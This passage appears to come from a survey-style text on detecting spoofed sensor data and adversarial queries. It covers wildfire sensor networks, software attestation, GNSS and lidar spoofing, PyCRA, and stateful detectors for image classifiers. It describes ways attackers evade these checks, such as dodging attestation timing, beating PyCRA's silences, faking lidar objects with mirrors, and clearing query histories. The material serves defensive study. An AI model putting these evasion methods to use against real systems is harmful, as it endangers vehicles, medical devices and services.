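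The better controller gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because a controller that acts on a false frequency reading steers the grid towards the wrong frequency. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can send readings that exactly match the model's predictions while moving the real system into any state. By this measure, the damage would then be unlimited for every detector of this kind.

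### How many false readings a network can tolerate

Damage in the wildfire network is less gradual. A few false readings of 61 °C can send out a crew, while the same number at 59 °C have no effect. A more useful measure is the number of false readings the network can tolerate before an attacker can spoof or mask an event undetected. Illiano and colleagues estimate this number in *Determining Resilience Gains from Anomaly Detection for Event Integrity*, using their search for the damaging false readings most likely to go undetected.

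As an invented example of what such a search can find, suppose sensors stand in a line and all report 20 °C. The base station declares a fire when three in a row report more than 60 °C. Without a detector, an attacker must compromise three sensors to spoof a fire, so the network tolerates two.

A detector could flag any two neighbours whose readings differ by more than 25 °C, the largest difference that real fires cause at this spacing. Three sensors faked at 61 °C beside sensors correctly reading 20 °C would trigger it. To avoid that, the attacker has to fake a gradual slope on both sides, such as 45, 61, 61, 61 and 45 °C, which takes five sensors. At the end of the line, the attacker needs a slope on only one side, so four are enough. The network therefore tolerates three false readings, one more than without the detector, and is most vulnerable at its two ends.

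The result depends on how far apart the sensors are. If they are closer together, a real fire causes smaller differences between neighbours, so the detector can use a stricter limit.

| Spacing | Limit on neighbours' difference | Sensors needed to spoof a fire, mid-line | At the end | Readings tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 50 °C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 25 °C | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Close | 15 °C | 7 | 5 | 4 |

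With wide spacing, the detector adds nothing. To tolerate four false readings, an operator would need the close spacing and would have to pay for more sensors to cover the same hillside.

Illiano and colleagues automate this kind of decision with a method that takes the required resilience as input and designs a deployment that meets it. They also used the search to estimate how much anomaly detection adds to a wildfire network's resilience, and studied the false measurements the search produced to find the detector's weaknesses.

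The number of false readings a network can tolerate may be different for spoofing and masking. In the medium-spaced line, a small fire might heat five sensors to 65 °C. If the attacker controls only the middle one and reports 59 °C, there are no longer three readings in a row above 60 °C, and no neighbours differ by more than 6 °C. An attacker needs more than three false readings to spoof a fire in this network, but only one to hide this fire.

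The estimate of the tolerated number is also too high if the search misses an attack that needs fewer sensors. Similarly, a weak search for adaptive attacks on an image detector makes the defence look stronger than it is. Anyone can check every case by hand in the line of sensors, but a real network has too many combinations of sensors and readings for that.

### Asking a node to prove its software

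An operator who can't rely on the readings can use attestation to check the node's software. The base station sends the node an unpredictable number. The node uses it to start a checksum, a calculation over the contents of its memory, and sends back the result. The base station has a record of what the memory should contain, so it can calculate the correct result and compare the two.

A compromised node could keep a copy of the original software and calculate the checksum from that. Some methods prevent this by timing the reply. The node must read its memory in an unpredictable order, so altered software needs extra instructions to redirect each read to the copy, which slows it down. Steiner implemented an attack of this kind that added only two instructions to each pass through the calculation's main loop. The base station makes the node repeat the loop enough times for the delay to be measurable.

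If the method's assumptions hold, a compromised node almost always fails and an uncompromised one always passes. The method is much more reliable than inspecting measurements, but it has several drawbacks and limits.

One drawback is higher energy use. If the base station attests a node after every reading, the node handles three messages instead of one. It also has to keep its radio on while it waits for a possible challenge. The radio in Steiner's simulations uses 62 milliwatts when receiving and 1.4 when asleep, so listening uses about 44 times as much power as sleeping.

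Another limit is the gap between the check and the use of a reading. Attestation shows that a node's software was intact at one moment. An attacker may install malicious software after the check, send false data and restore the original before the next one. Steiner models the probability that an attacker gets away with this as

1 − e^(−λ(1/AF − 1))

AF is the attestation frequency, the average number of attestations per reading, and λ depends on how quickly the attacker can swap the software. With λ = 0.5, the probability is zero if the base station attests after every reading, about 39% if it attests after every second reading, and about 63% if it attests after every third.

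Attestation also cannot detect physical tampering, such as a match held near a thermometer, though inspecting the measurements may reveal it. Attestation can, however, expose a compromised node that inspection would miss because the node still reports accurate temperatures while leaking confidential data.

Radio delays are another practical difficulty. The base station has to allow for them, but the allowance must be too short for a compromised node to finish its slower calculation in time. If cheating makes the calculation 10% slower and the base station allows half a second for delays, the honest calculation must take at least five seconds. Steiner's later work proposes sending several challenges with shorter time limits and accepting the node if it answers one of them in time. With an allowance of 0.05 seconds, each calculation needs only half a second. If an honest node has a 70% chance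 of meeting each deadline, and the delays are independent, it has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of missing four in a row.

### Three ways to combine the checks

Attestation is more reliable than measurements inspection but uses more resources, so an operator can use inspection to decide when to attest. In *Unity is strength!*, Illiano and colleagues propose three ways of doing this, which switch between the methods at different stages. Steiner's thesis describes them in more detail.

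**Detect and Attest** uses only the detection step of measurements inspection. When the base station detects an anomaly, it attests every node. Detection is the most reliable part of inspection, and attestation then finds the culprits. The attestation frequency equals the probability that detection triggers, which the previous section calculated for a similar case:

AF = P(no attack) × FPR + P(attack) × TPR

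If attacks occur in 1% of rounds and the detection step has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 98%, then

AF = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0197

or about 2%. A network of 200 nodes that reports every four minutes sends 72,000 readings a day. Attesting after every reading would take 72,000 attestations, while Detect and Attest needs about 1,400.

The false alarms among these triggers only use some battery power here, but they would be a serious problem if each one sent a crew to the hillside. The assumed attack rate is also high, at about one attack every seven hours. If attacks occurred in only one round in 10,000, the attestation frequency would fall to about 1%, and false alarms would account for nearly all of the battery power used for attestation.

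**Group Subset Attestation** is meant to save more energy by using the groups of similarly behaving sensors that inspection produces. After an alarm, the base station attests randomly chosen members of each group. It stops when the number of passes and the number of failures differ by more than a set fraction of the group's size, then applies the majority result to all members. In the simulations, this fraction was 25%, and the base station attested about a quarter of the nodes.

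In a group of 20, the difference must exceed five. If the first six nodes all fail, the base station treats all 20 as malicious without checking the other 14. If passes and failures are mixed, it attests more nodes, possibly the whole group.

The shortcut works well when every member of a group is malicious or every member is honest. But nodes are grouped by their readings, so a compromised node that still reports accurate temperatures will be grouped with honest ones. In a group of three, a single attestation is enough to exceed 25%. If the base station chooses the compromised node, it will wrongly classify the other two as compromised. An attacker could exploit this by letting compromised nodes keep reporting accurate readings among honest neighbours.

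**Cascade** runs the whole of measurements inspection and attests only the sensors that it judges malicious. This seems the most economical choice, because the base station checks only its suspects, but it performs worst. Its true positive rate is

TPR(Cascade) = TPR(inspection) × TPR(attestation)

so it can never exceed the rate for inspection, which levels off near 50% in a network with many colluding sensors. Attestation can clear an honest sensor that inspection has blamed, but it cannot find a malicious sensor that inspection has cleared, because the base station never attests that one.

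Making inspection flag more sensors does not solve this, because it reaches that limit only by flagging nearly every honest sensor too. Cascade would then attest almost the whole network after every reading and still miss about half of the compromised sensors. Detect and Attest avoids the problem by ignoring which sensors inspection identifies as responsible.

### Results in the simulated wildfire network

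Steiner and Illiano compared the strategies in the simulated network of 200 sensors described in the previous section. The battery figures are for two AA batteries per node.

| Method | Malicious sensors identified | Battery life, 50 malicious (days) | Battery life, 150 malicious (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 49 | 48 |
| Measurements inspection | close to 50% | 47 | 49 |
| Attestation every round | close to 100% | 36 | 31 |
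| Detect and Attest | about 99% | 43 | 47 |
| Group Subset Attestation | about 96% | 47 | 48 |
| Cascade | close to 50% | 47 | 49 |

Illiano and colleagues summarise the results as detection rates of 96–99% with a power overhead of 1–10% over measurements inspection alone. That range applies to Detect and Attest and to Group Subset Attestation, but not to Cascade. Attesting every round used 33–58% more energy than inspection did.

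Cascade's one advantage over inspection was that, with 50 malicious sensors, attestation cleared all the honest sensors that inspection had wrongly flagged. Detect and Attest also had almost no false positives. Group Subset Attestation wrongly flagged noticeably more honest sensors when 150 of the 200 were malicious. Steiner considers this acceptable because a network in that condition needs a thorough recovery anyway.

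Small differences in battery life probably mean little. With 150 malicious sensors, the network lasted a day longer with inspection than with no check, even though inspection runs on the base station and cannot save the nodes energy. Random variation between runs could therefore explain the whole 1% overhead of Group Subset Attestation, but the saving compared with constant attestation is far too large to explain this way.

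The combinations also take longer to respond. Detect and Attest identified 99% of the malicious sensors at once, but only after the base station had detected an anomaly. In the slower cases, the attacker could send false readings for nearly two hours without any attestation.

The results depend on assumptions that favour attestation: the attacker cannot compromise the base station or modify the nodes' hardware, every node is within direct radio range, and the base station knows the longest possible radio delay. Steiner himself later argues that the last assumption is often unrealistic, because other wireless devices can interfere and many networks have no fixed transmission schedule.

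The order of the checks may matter too. To avoid radio collisions, the base station attests one node at a time. If each check took one second, the last of 200 nodes would have more than three minutes to restore its original software after sending a false reading. Choosing the order at random would at least prevent the attacker from knowing which nodes had the most time.

### Attacks that never trigger the check

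None of the three combinations runs attestation until inspection detects an anomaly, so an attacker who stays below the detection threshold also avoids attestation, however reliable it is. A good way to judge the trigger is therefore by how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. If the attacker can only shift a few temperatures slightly, an operator may accept the risk, but if they can spoof or mask a fire, the network needs some checks that run even without an alarm.

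Illiano proposes combining inspection with attestation partly for the extreme case where an attacker has compromised most of the network. But if the attacker controls nearly all the sensors, there may be no anomaly to trigger attestation.

Attesting a few random nodes in every round would help here. Steiner considers random sampling unreliable unless the sample is about as large as the number of honest nodes. Only a sample larger than that number is certain to include a malicious node, but a much smaller one is very likely to include one when many nodes are malicious. If 150 of 200 nodes are malicious, the chance that ten random nodes are all honest is less than one in a million. If 50 are malicious, the chance is about 5%.

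Sampling is much less likely to detect a small attack. If only three nodes are compromised, which was enough to spoof a fire on the hillside, ten random checks have a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the checks for ten rounds raises this to about 79%, as long as the malicious software stays in place. Ten checks per round also give an attestation frequency of 5%, more than twice that of Detect and Attest in the earlier calculation.

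## Evidence that the attacker does not control

Attestation lets the base station check something other than the readings. Extra evidence could also help other detectors. Tramèr's proof assumes that the detector has only the input, so it does not rule out an easy test for a detector that has other evidence as well.

Extra evidence helps less if the attacker can forge it too. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack has a 1% chance of getting past both. If whatever fools the first check also fools the second, the chance is still 10%. Most real cases are in between, because the attacker can forge the extra evidence but needs more equipment, money or time to do it.

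### Gyroscopes and compasses

Two sensors of the same kind usually share weaknesses, but sensors that work on different physical principles may not. A phone's gyroscope measures how fast the phone is turning, using a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency, about 27 kHz in some Samsung phones, makes the gyroscope report turns that never happened. The phone's magnetometer, an electronic compass, does not respond to sound, but a nearby coil of wire can falsify its readings.

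In *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues built one detector that uses a single sensor and another that compares two sensors. The single-sensor detector uses a classifier to judge whether a stretch of readings looks normal, based on simple features such as their maximum and average. When trained on examples of the attacks, it was right 97.8–99.0% of the time for the gyroscope in live tests on two phones. When trained only on normal readings, it was right 99% of the time on one phone but only 72% and 75% on two others.

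Neither version can catch an attacker who controls the readings completely, because such an attacker can replay genuine readings from an earlier walk, which contain nothing unusual.

The second detector can catch a replay because the two sensors have to agree. When a phone turns, the Earth's magnetic field seems, from the phone's point of view, to turn the other way. If B is the field that the magnetometer reports and ω is the rotation that the gyroscope reports, then

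dB/dt = −ω × B

The size of the right-hand side is |ω| |B| sin θ, where θ is the angle between the axis of rotation and the field. For example, if the gyroscope reports a turn of 1 radian per second about an axis at right angles to a field of 50 microtesla, the magnetometer's reading should change by 50 microtesla per second. If the reading stays constant, one of the sensors is wrong, though the mismatch alone does not show which. The detector averages the squared difference between the two sides of the equation and raises an alarm if most of the averages in a short period are too large.

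This detector was right 97.0–99.0% of the time on the same two phones, and 74.4% of the time in a simpler test on recordings from an iPhone. If a detector made one decision a second and 2% of its decisions in normal use were false alarms, it would raise 72 false alarms an hour.

The comparison also cannot check rotation about the direction of the magnetic field, because sin θ is then zero and the magnetometer's reading does not change. An attacker who could make the gyroscope report exactly that rotation would pass the test.

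The method assumes that an attacker cannot control both sensors. Tharayil and colleagues tested this and found that a magnetic field at about 27 kHz also disturbed the gyroscope, possibly because a metal cover inside the phone turned the field into vibrations. The effect was weak, and they could disrupt the gyroscope but not choose its readings. So the two sensors are not fully independent, but forging consistent readings from both would be much harder than forging readings from one.

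An attacker can get around the test more easily by moving the phone. Some Chinese students who had to walk 10,000 steps a day used gadgets that produced 6,000 to 7,000 false steps an hour. If a gadget rocks the phone, it leaves the sensors intact, so both report the movement correctly and agree with each other.

### Satellite positions and inertial sensors

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The signals are faint at ground level, and the format of the ordinary civilian ones is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and make the receiver report a false position. Inertial sensors provide a check because they measure acceleration and rotation without using radio signals.

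Position estimates from accelerometers drift because the system has to integrate the measured acceleration twice, and small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error b causes a position error of ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 m/s², the position is off by 0.5 m after ten seconds, 18 m after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. A false position that suddenly jumps by 100 m is therefore easy to detect, but one that moves slowly away from the true position can look like drift.

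Many navigation systems also use the satellite position to correct the inertial sensors. A false signal that shifts the position slowly enough can then corrupt the inertial estimate too, without the attacker touching those sensors. Aircraft and ships can add references that a false satellite signal does not affect, such as radio beacons on the ground or a radar image of the coast.

A more sensitive test uses movements that a distant attacker cannot predict, such as those of a car passing over bumps in the road. A good receiver can track the radio wave itself precisely enough to register these small movements, and the inertial sensors register them too. A false signal will not reflect these movements, so it will not match the inertial readings.

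GPS World's *GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes a test of this idea designed by researchers at the University of Texas. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system, of which GPS is one.) The researchers used recordings from a car in the centre of Austin, with the true position known to within 10 cm, and tried both an industrial inertial sensor and a cheap consumer one. Broadcasting false signals in a city is illegal without permission, so they altered the recorded measurements instead.

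They could do this by adding a fixed offset to the position or by giving the receiver measurements from a slightly different moment. A fixed offset keeps every real bump in the signal, so a detector that looks for mismatched bumps would find none. Measurements from a different moment put the bumps at the wrong times, as a real attacker's signal would, and the smaller the time shift, the harder the attack is to detect. The test was deliberately severe because the altered data contained no trace of the genuine signals, which a real attacker could achieve only by placing a separate transmitter in line with each satellite.

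The bumps are good evidence only while the vehicle moves unpredictably. A parked car or a ship on a calm sea produces few of them, and an attacker who hid a motion sensor in the car might be able to copy them.

Inertial sensors can also check lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Some robots find their position by matching lidar scans to a map that they build as they move. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that injects false points in a changing pattern so that the robot misjudges its movement. The paper reports that comparing the result with inertial sensor data accurately detects the attack and reduces the resulting position error. Inertial estimates drift over time, so this check should work better against sudden false movements than slow ones.

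### Colour and depth

A depth camera measures the distance to each point in a scene, so it can tell a flat picture from a solid object. A life-size photograph of a face has the right colours but is flat, whereas a real nose is several centimetres closer to the camera than the ears. To fool a camera that checks both colour and depth, the attacker needs a mask with the right colours and shape. Making one takes more work than printing a photograph, but many people could do it.

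Depth is less useful when the attack changes only the surface of a real object. Stickers on a stop sign do not change its shape, so a detector that measured an octagon could flag the label "speed limit" as suspect. But it could not detect a change from one speed limit to another if both signs are round.

Some systems use a neural network to estimate depth from the colour image instead of measuring it. An attacker who alters the image can also change the resulting depth map, so the map is not independent evidence.

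### Switching off the sensor's own signal

Active sensors, such as radar and lidar, emit energy and measure what comes back. They can test whether the returning signal is genuine by briefly pausing their transmissions. The reflections should then disappear, so any energy the sensor still receives must come from another source.

PyCRA, which Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe in full after a first version in 2015, does this at random moments. If the sensor normally emits a signal A(t), PyCRA makes it emit

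B(t) = u(t) A(t)

where u(t) is usually 1 but drops to 0 at times that only the sensor knows. One of the test cases was a magnetic sensor like those that measure wheel speed for a car's anti-lock brakes. In a simulation, a false speed from one rear wheel made a car skid off an icy road.

An attacker who does not notice the silence keeps transmitting, which reveals the attack. A more careful attacker watches for the silence and stops, but no transmitter can stop instantly, and PyCRA relies on that delay to detect the attack.

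The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, which could hide what is left of the attacker's. PyCRA therefore predicts how the sensor's output ŷ should fade and compares the prediction with the measured output y over T readings:

g = (1/T) Σ (y − ŷ)²

PyCRA raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold based on the normal noise. In one demonstration, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear after the silence began, while the sensor's own signal took about 15 times as long. The difference still exceeded the threshold, so PyCRA detected the attack.

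*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to bypass it. A digital sensor measures at intervals and records nothing in between. If the attacker can notice the silence and stop before the next measurement, the sensor records nothing suspicious. If the attacker needs 2 milliseconds to do this, a sensor that measures every half a millisecond would record several false values during the silence, but one that measures every 5 milliseconds might record none.

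Shin and colleagues built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter, a device that counts the drops in an intravenous drip, and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. A sensor that measures faster would make this harder. Shoukry and colleagues also propose adding a noisy period around each silence to make the silence harder to notice. But the timing of a silence is secret only until it begins, and after that the outcome depends on whether the attacker's equipment or the sensor is faster.

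PyCRA also assumes that the object it measures is genuine. A false object that only reflects the sensor's signal, such as a mirror, returns no signal when the sensor stops emitting, so PyCRA does not detect it. The method cannot protect the thermometers in a wildfire network, because they emit no signal to switch off.

### Shadows and brightness in lidar data

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses in many directions and timing their reflections. A pulse takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach an object 10 m away and return. An attacker who sends a pulse to the sensor at the right moment can therefore create a false point at a chosen distance, and enough of these points in the right arrangement look like a car.

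In 2020, attackers could inject at most about 200 points, too few to imitate a whole car at close range. But a real car also produces few points when it is far away or mostly hidden. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* showed that an attacker could copy such a sparse pattern and place it directly in front of the victim's vehicle, where the detection software would still identify it as a car.

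*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) also proposed checking the pattern against two physical rules. If a nearby car has few points because an object in front hides it, the lidar should have detected that object too. If nothing is in front, laser pulses should not pass through the car and reflect off objects behind it. The sparse copies broke one rule or the other.

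A solid object also leaves a shadow, an area behind it that the laser cannot reach. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) flags objects that lack a convincing shadow. The paper reports an effective range of 10 m for the lidar it studied. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car at 20 m has about a quarter as many as the same car at 10 m. Beyond the effective range, an attacker might inject enough points to imitate both the object and its shadow. The paper acknowledges that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the lidar's full point density.

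Attackers have since come much closer to that. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar attacks, reports that they can now inject thousands of points per frame, enough to form shapes that look like objects. The rules about shadows and solid surfaces still hold, but attackers can now more easily produce false data that obeys them.

#### Newer lidars

Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give the pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with one another. The features also make attacks harder, because a false pulse must match a secret that changes constantly. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that some attacks still succeeded more than 35% of the time despite random timing. It describes fingerprinting as effective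 but not foolproof, because some attack frequencies happen to match the fingerprint.

An attacker who wants to hide an object does not need to learn the lidar's secret timing or pulse fingerprint. The attacker can fire pulses much faster than the lidar does, so that nearly every measurement picks up false returns and the real ones are lost among them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier tests in which neither random timing nor fingerprinting prevented serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

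The resulting cloud of random points may be easy to recognise as an attack, but recognising the attack does not reveal where the pedestrian is. The 2026 work therefore tries to recover the real objects from the full record of returning light, which contains more information than the distances a lidar normally reports.

An attack that removes an object's lidar points may still leave its shadow, the empty area behind it, and some detectors search for such gaps. They miss the object if the attacker also fills in the shadow. All of these checks assume that the lidar has not been tampered with, but *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malicious software inside the sensor that an attacker can activate from a distance.

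#### Mirrors

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can also create false objects without a laser, by using mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses. If a mirror 5 m ahead reflects the light onto a wall 7 m from the mirror, the lidar reports a surface 12 m ahead, because it calculates positions as if light always travels in a straight line. The mirror also hides whatever is behind it.

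These points come from the lidar's own pulses, so they have the right timing and fingerprint, and putting a secret in the pulse gives no protection against them. They also have the shape and density of a real surface, because they come from one.

Signal strength may not reveal a false surface that a mirror creates in lidar data. The strength of a reflection depends on how much light the surface reflects and falls with the square of the distance, but a lidar does not know in advance what a surface is made of. If a wall reflects 50% of the light and the mirror reflects 80% on each of two passes, the false surface appears to reflect 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%, as an ordinary, slightly darker wall would.

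*MirrorGuard* (2026) notes that an existing detector, which looks for unusually bright objects, misses these dim reflections. A test for unusually dark points catches them but also flags asphalt, shadows and other dark surfaces. *MirrorGuard* instead uses other physical consequences of reflection to remove the false points before the car's software looks for objects.

A camera could help check the lidar, because it would not show an object that the lidar falsely reports. But cameras also miss real objects in poor light or behind obstructions. A car that ignored every lidar object the camera could not confirm might hit a pedestrian in the dark, but if it always trusted the lidar, the mirror attack would work. *Seeing is Deceiving* argues that the attack exploits this ambiguity.

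### The history of queries

Operators of online image classifiers can also look for evidence of an attack in the query history. An attacker who cannot inspect the model has to learn about it by submitting images and looking at the labels. Each image differs slightly from the last, so the service receives thousands of almost identical images. This pattern does not look like normal use, even though the final altered image may look natural.

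*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a record of each user's recent queries. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar images have similar lists even after a small rotation or a change in brightness. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it. If the average is too small, the service closes the account and the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger it if a user submitted them in random order.

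They tested two standard attacks, one that estimates which changes to the image would most help the attack and one that moves along the boundary between two classes. They then tried to disguise the queries, for example by changing the brightness of each image or by having a neural network redraw it. The last column of the table is the number of queries divided by the number of detections.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
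|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, standard | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary, standard | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Estimation, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| Estimation, redrawn images | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, redrawn images | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |

The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it cannot raise an alarm before the 51st. It caught the standard attacks about as early as this limit allows. Redrawing the images delayed detection, but the attacker still needed nearly 100 accounts to produce one altered image.

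Much of this was due to the comparison network. When Chen and colleagues measured pixel distance instead, the attack with redrawn images triggered only 12 detections.

#### What an attack costs

An attack is still possible. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows when the next query would trigger an alarm. If the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can submit 10,000 random images to clear the record before continuing. Doing this 97 times would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices, compared with about $20 without the detector. If the service instead stores each query for 100 hours, waiting for the record to expire 97 times would take more than a year.

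This evidence comes from the attacker's own queries, so it is hard to forge but not independent of the attacker. Its value depends on how much an account or a query costs. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises the 2019 detector for clearing its record after each detection, which helps a persistent attacker with many accounts. *Blacklight* reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints that are quick to compare.

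*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) re-tested *Blacklight* and two similar detectors. *Blacklight* stopped every standard attack, but all three did worse against an attack that adapts to the defence's responses. When the service rejects a query, the attacker takes a larger step or tries a different variation until the service accepts one. The developers of another detector, *AdvQDet* (2024), later found that attacks of this type succeeded 37–100% of the time against *Blacklight* and a detector called PIHA.

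This attack depends on knowing which queries triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues had suggested hiding this by delaying account closures. If the service closes accounts only at set query counts, each 10% higher than the last, an attacker gets at most 10% more queries from each account. The attacker would still need about 88 accounts, down from 97, and each closure would reveal little about which query had caused it. Immediately rejecting suspicious queries gives the attacker much more information.

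*AdvQDet* reports that its detector caught all six adaptive attacks, within three queries on average, and that none succeeded. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports detecting standard attacks after about 20 queries, whereas those attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries to succeed. Both results come from the detectors' own developers, as *Blacklight*'s early results did.

Legitimate users can also send long series of similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which may show the same empty corridor for hours. The 0.1% false positive rate does not apply to this case, because it is based on a user who submits unrelated pictures in random order. An alternative is to flag accounts that send many images whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. A series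 of clear corridor pictures would not be flagged, but an attacker whose queries reach the boundary between two classes may already be close to success.

#### Attacks that leave no history

An attacker can do all the searching on a substitute model, as Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker does, and submit only the finished image. The service then receives one query and has no similar earlier queries to compare it with. Better methods of comparing queries cannot help, because the evidence of the search is on the attacker's own computer. The same applies if somebody steals the model or if the service relies on a public image encoder.

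An attacker who will accept any mistake does not need a search either. Chen and colleagues' classifier is right 92% of the time, so the attacker would need to try about 13 ordinary images, on average, to find one it mislabels.

To defend against attacks prepared on other models, Chen and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier trained on altered images from several such models. They then tested the defence on images altered to fool a separate model. With one type of attack, the ordinary classifier mislabelled 59.1% of these images and the specially trained one 16.4%. The specially trained classifier also mislabelled 14.6% of unaltered images, so the attack had little effect on it. However, the separate model lacked the special training, and an attack prepared on a closer copy of the classifier might have worked better.

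The special training would also cause more errors for ordinary users. The original classifier mislabels 7.8% of unaltered images, and the training would add about 68,000 errors per million such images.
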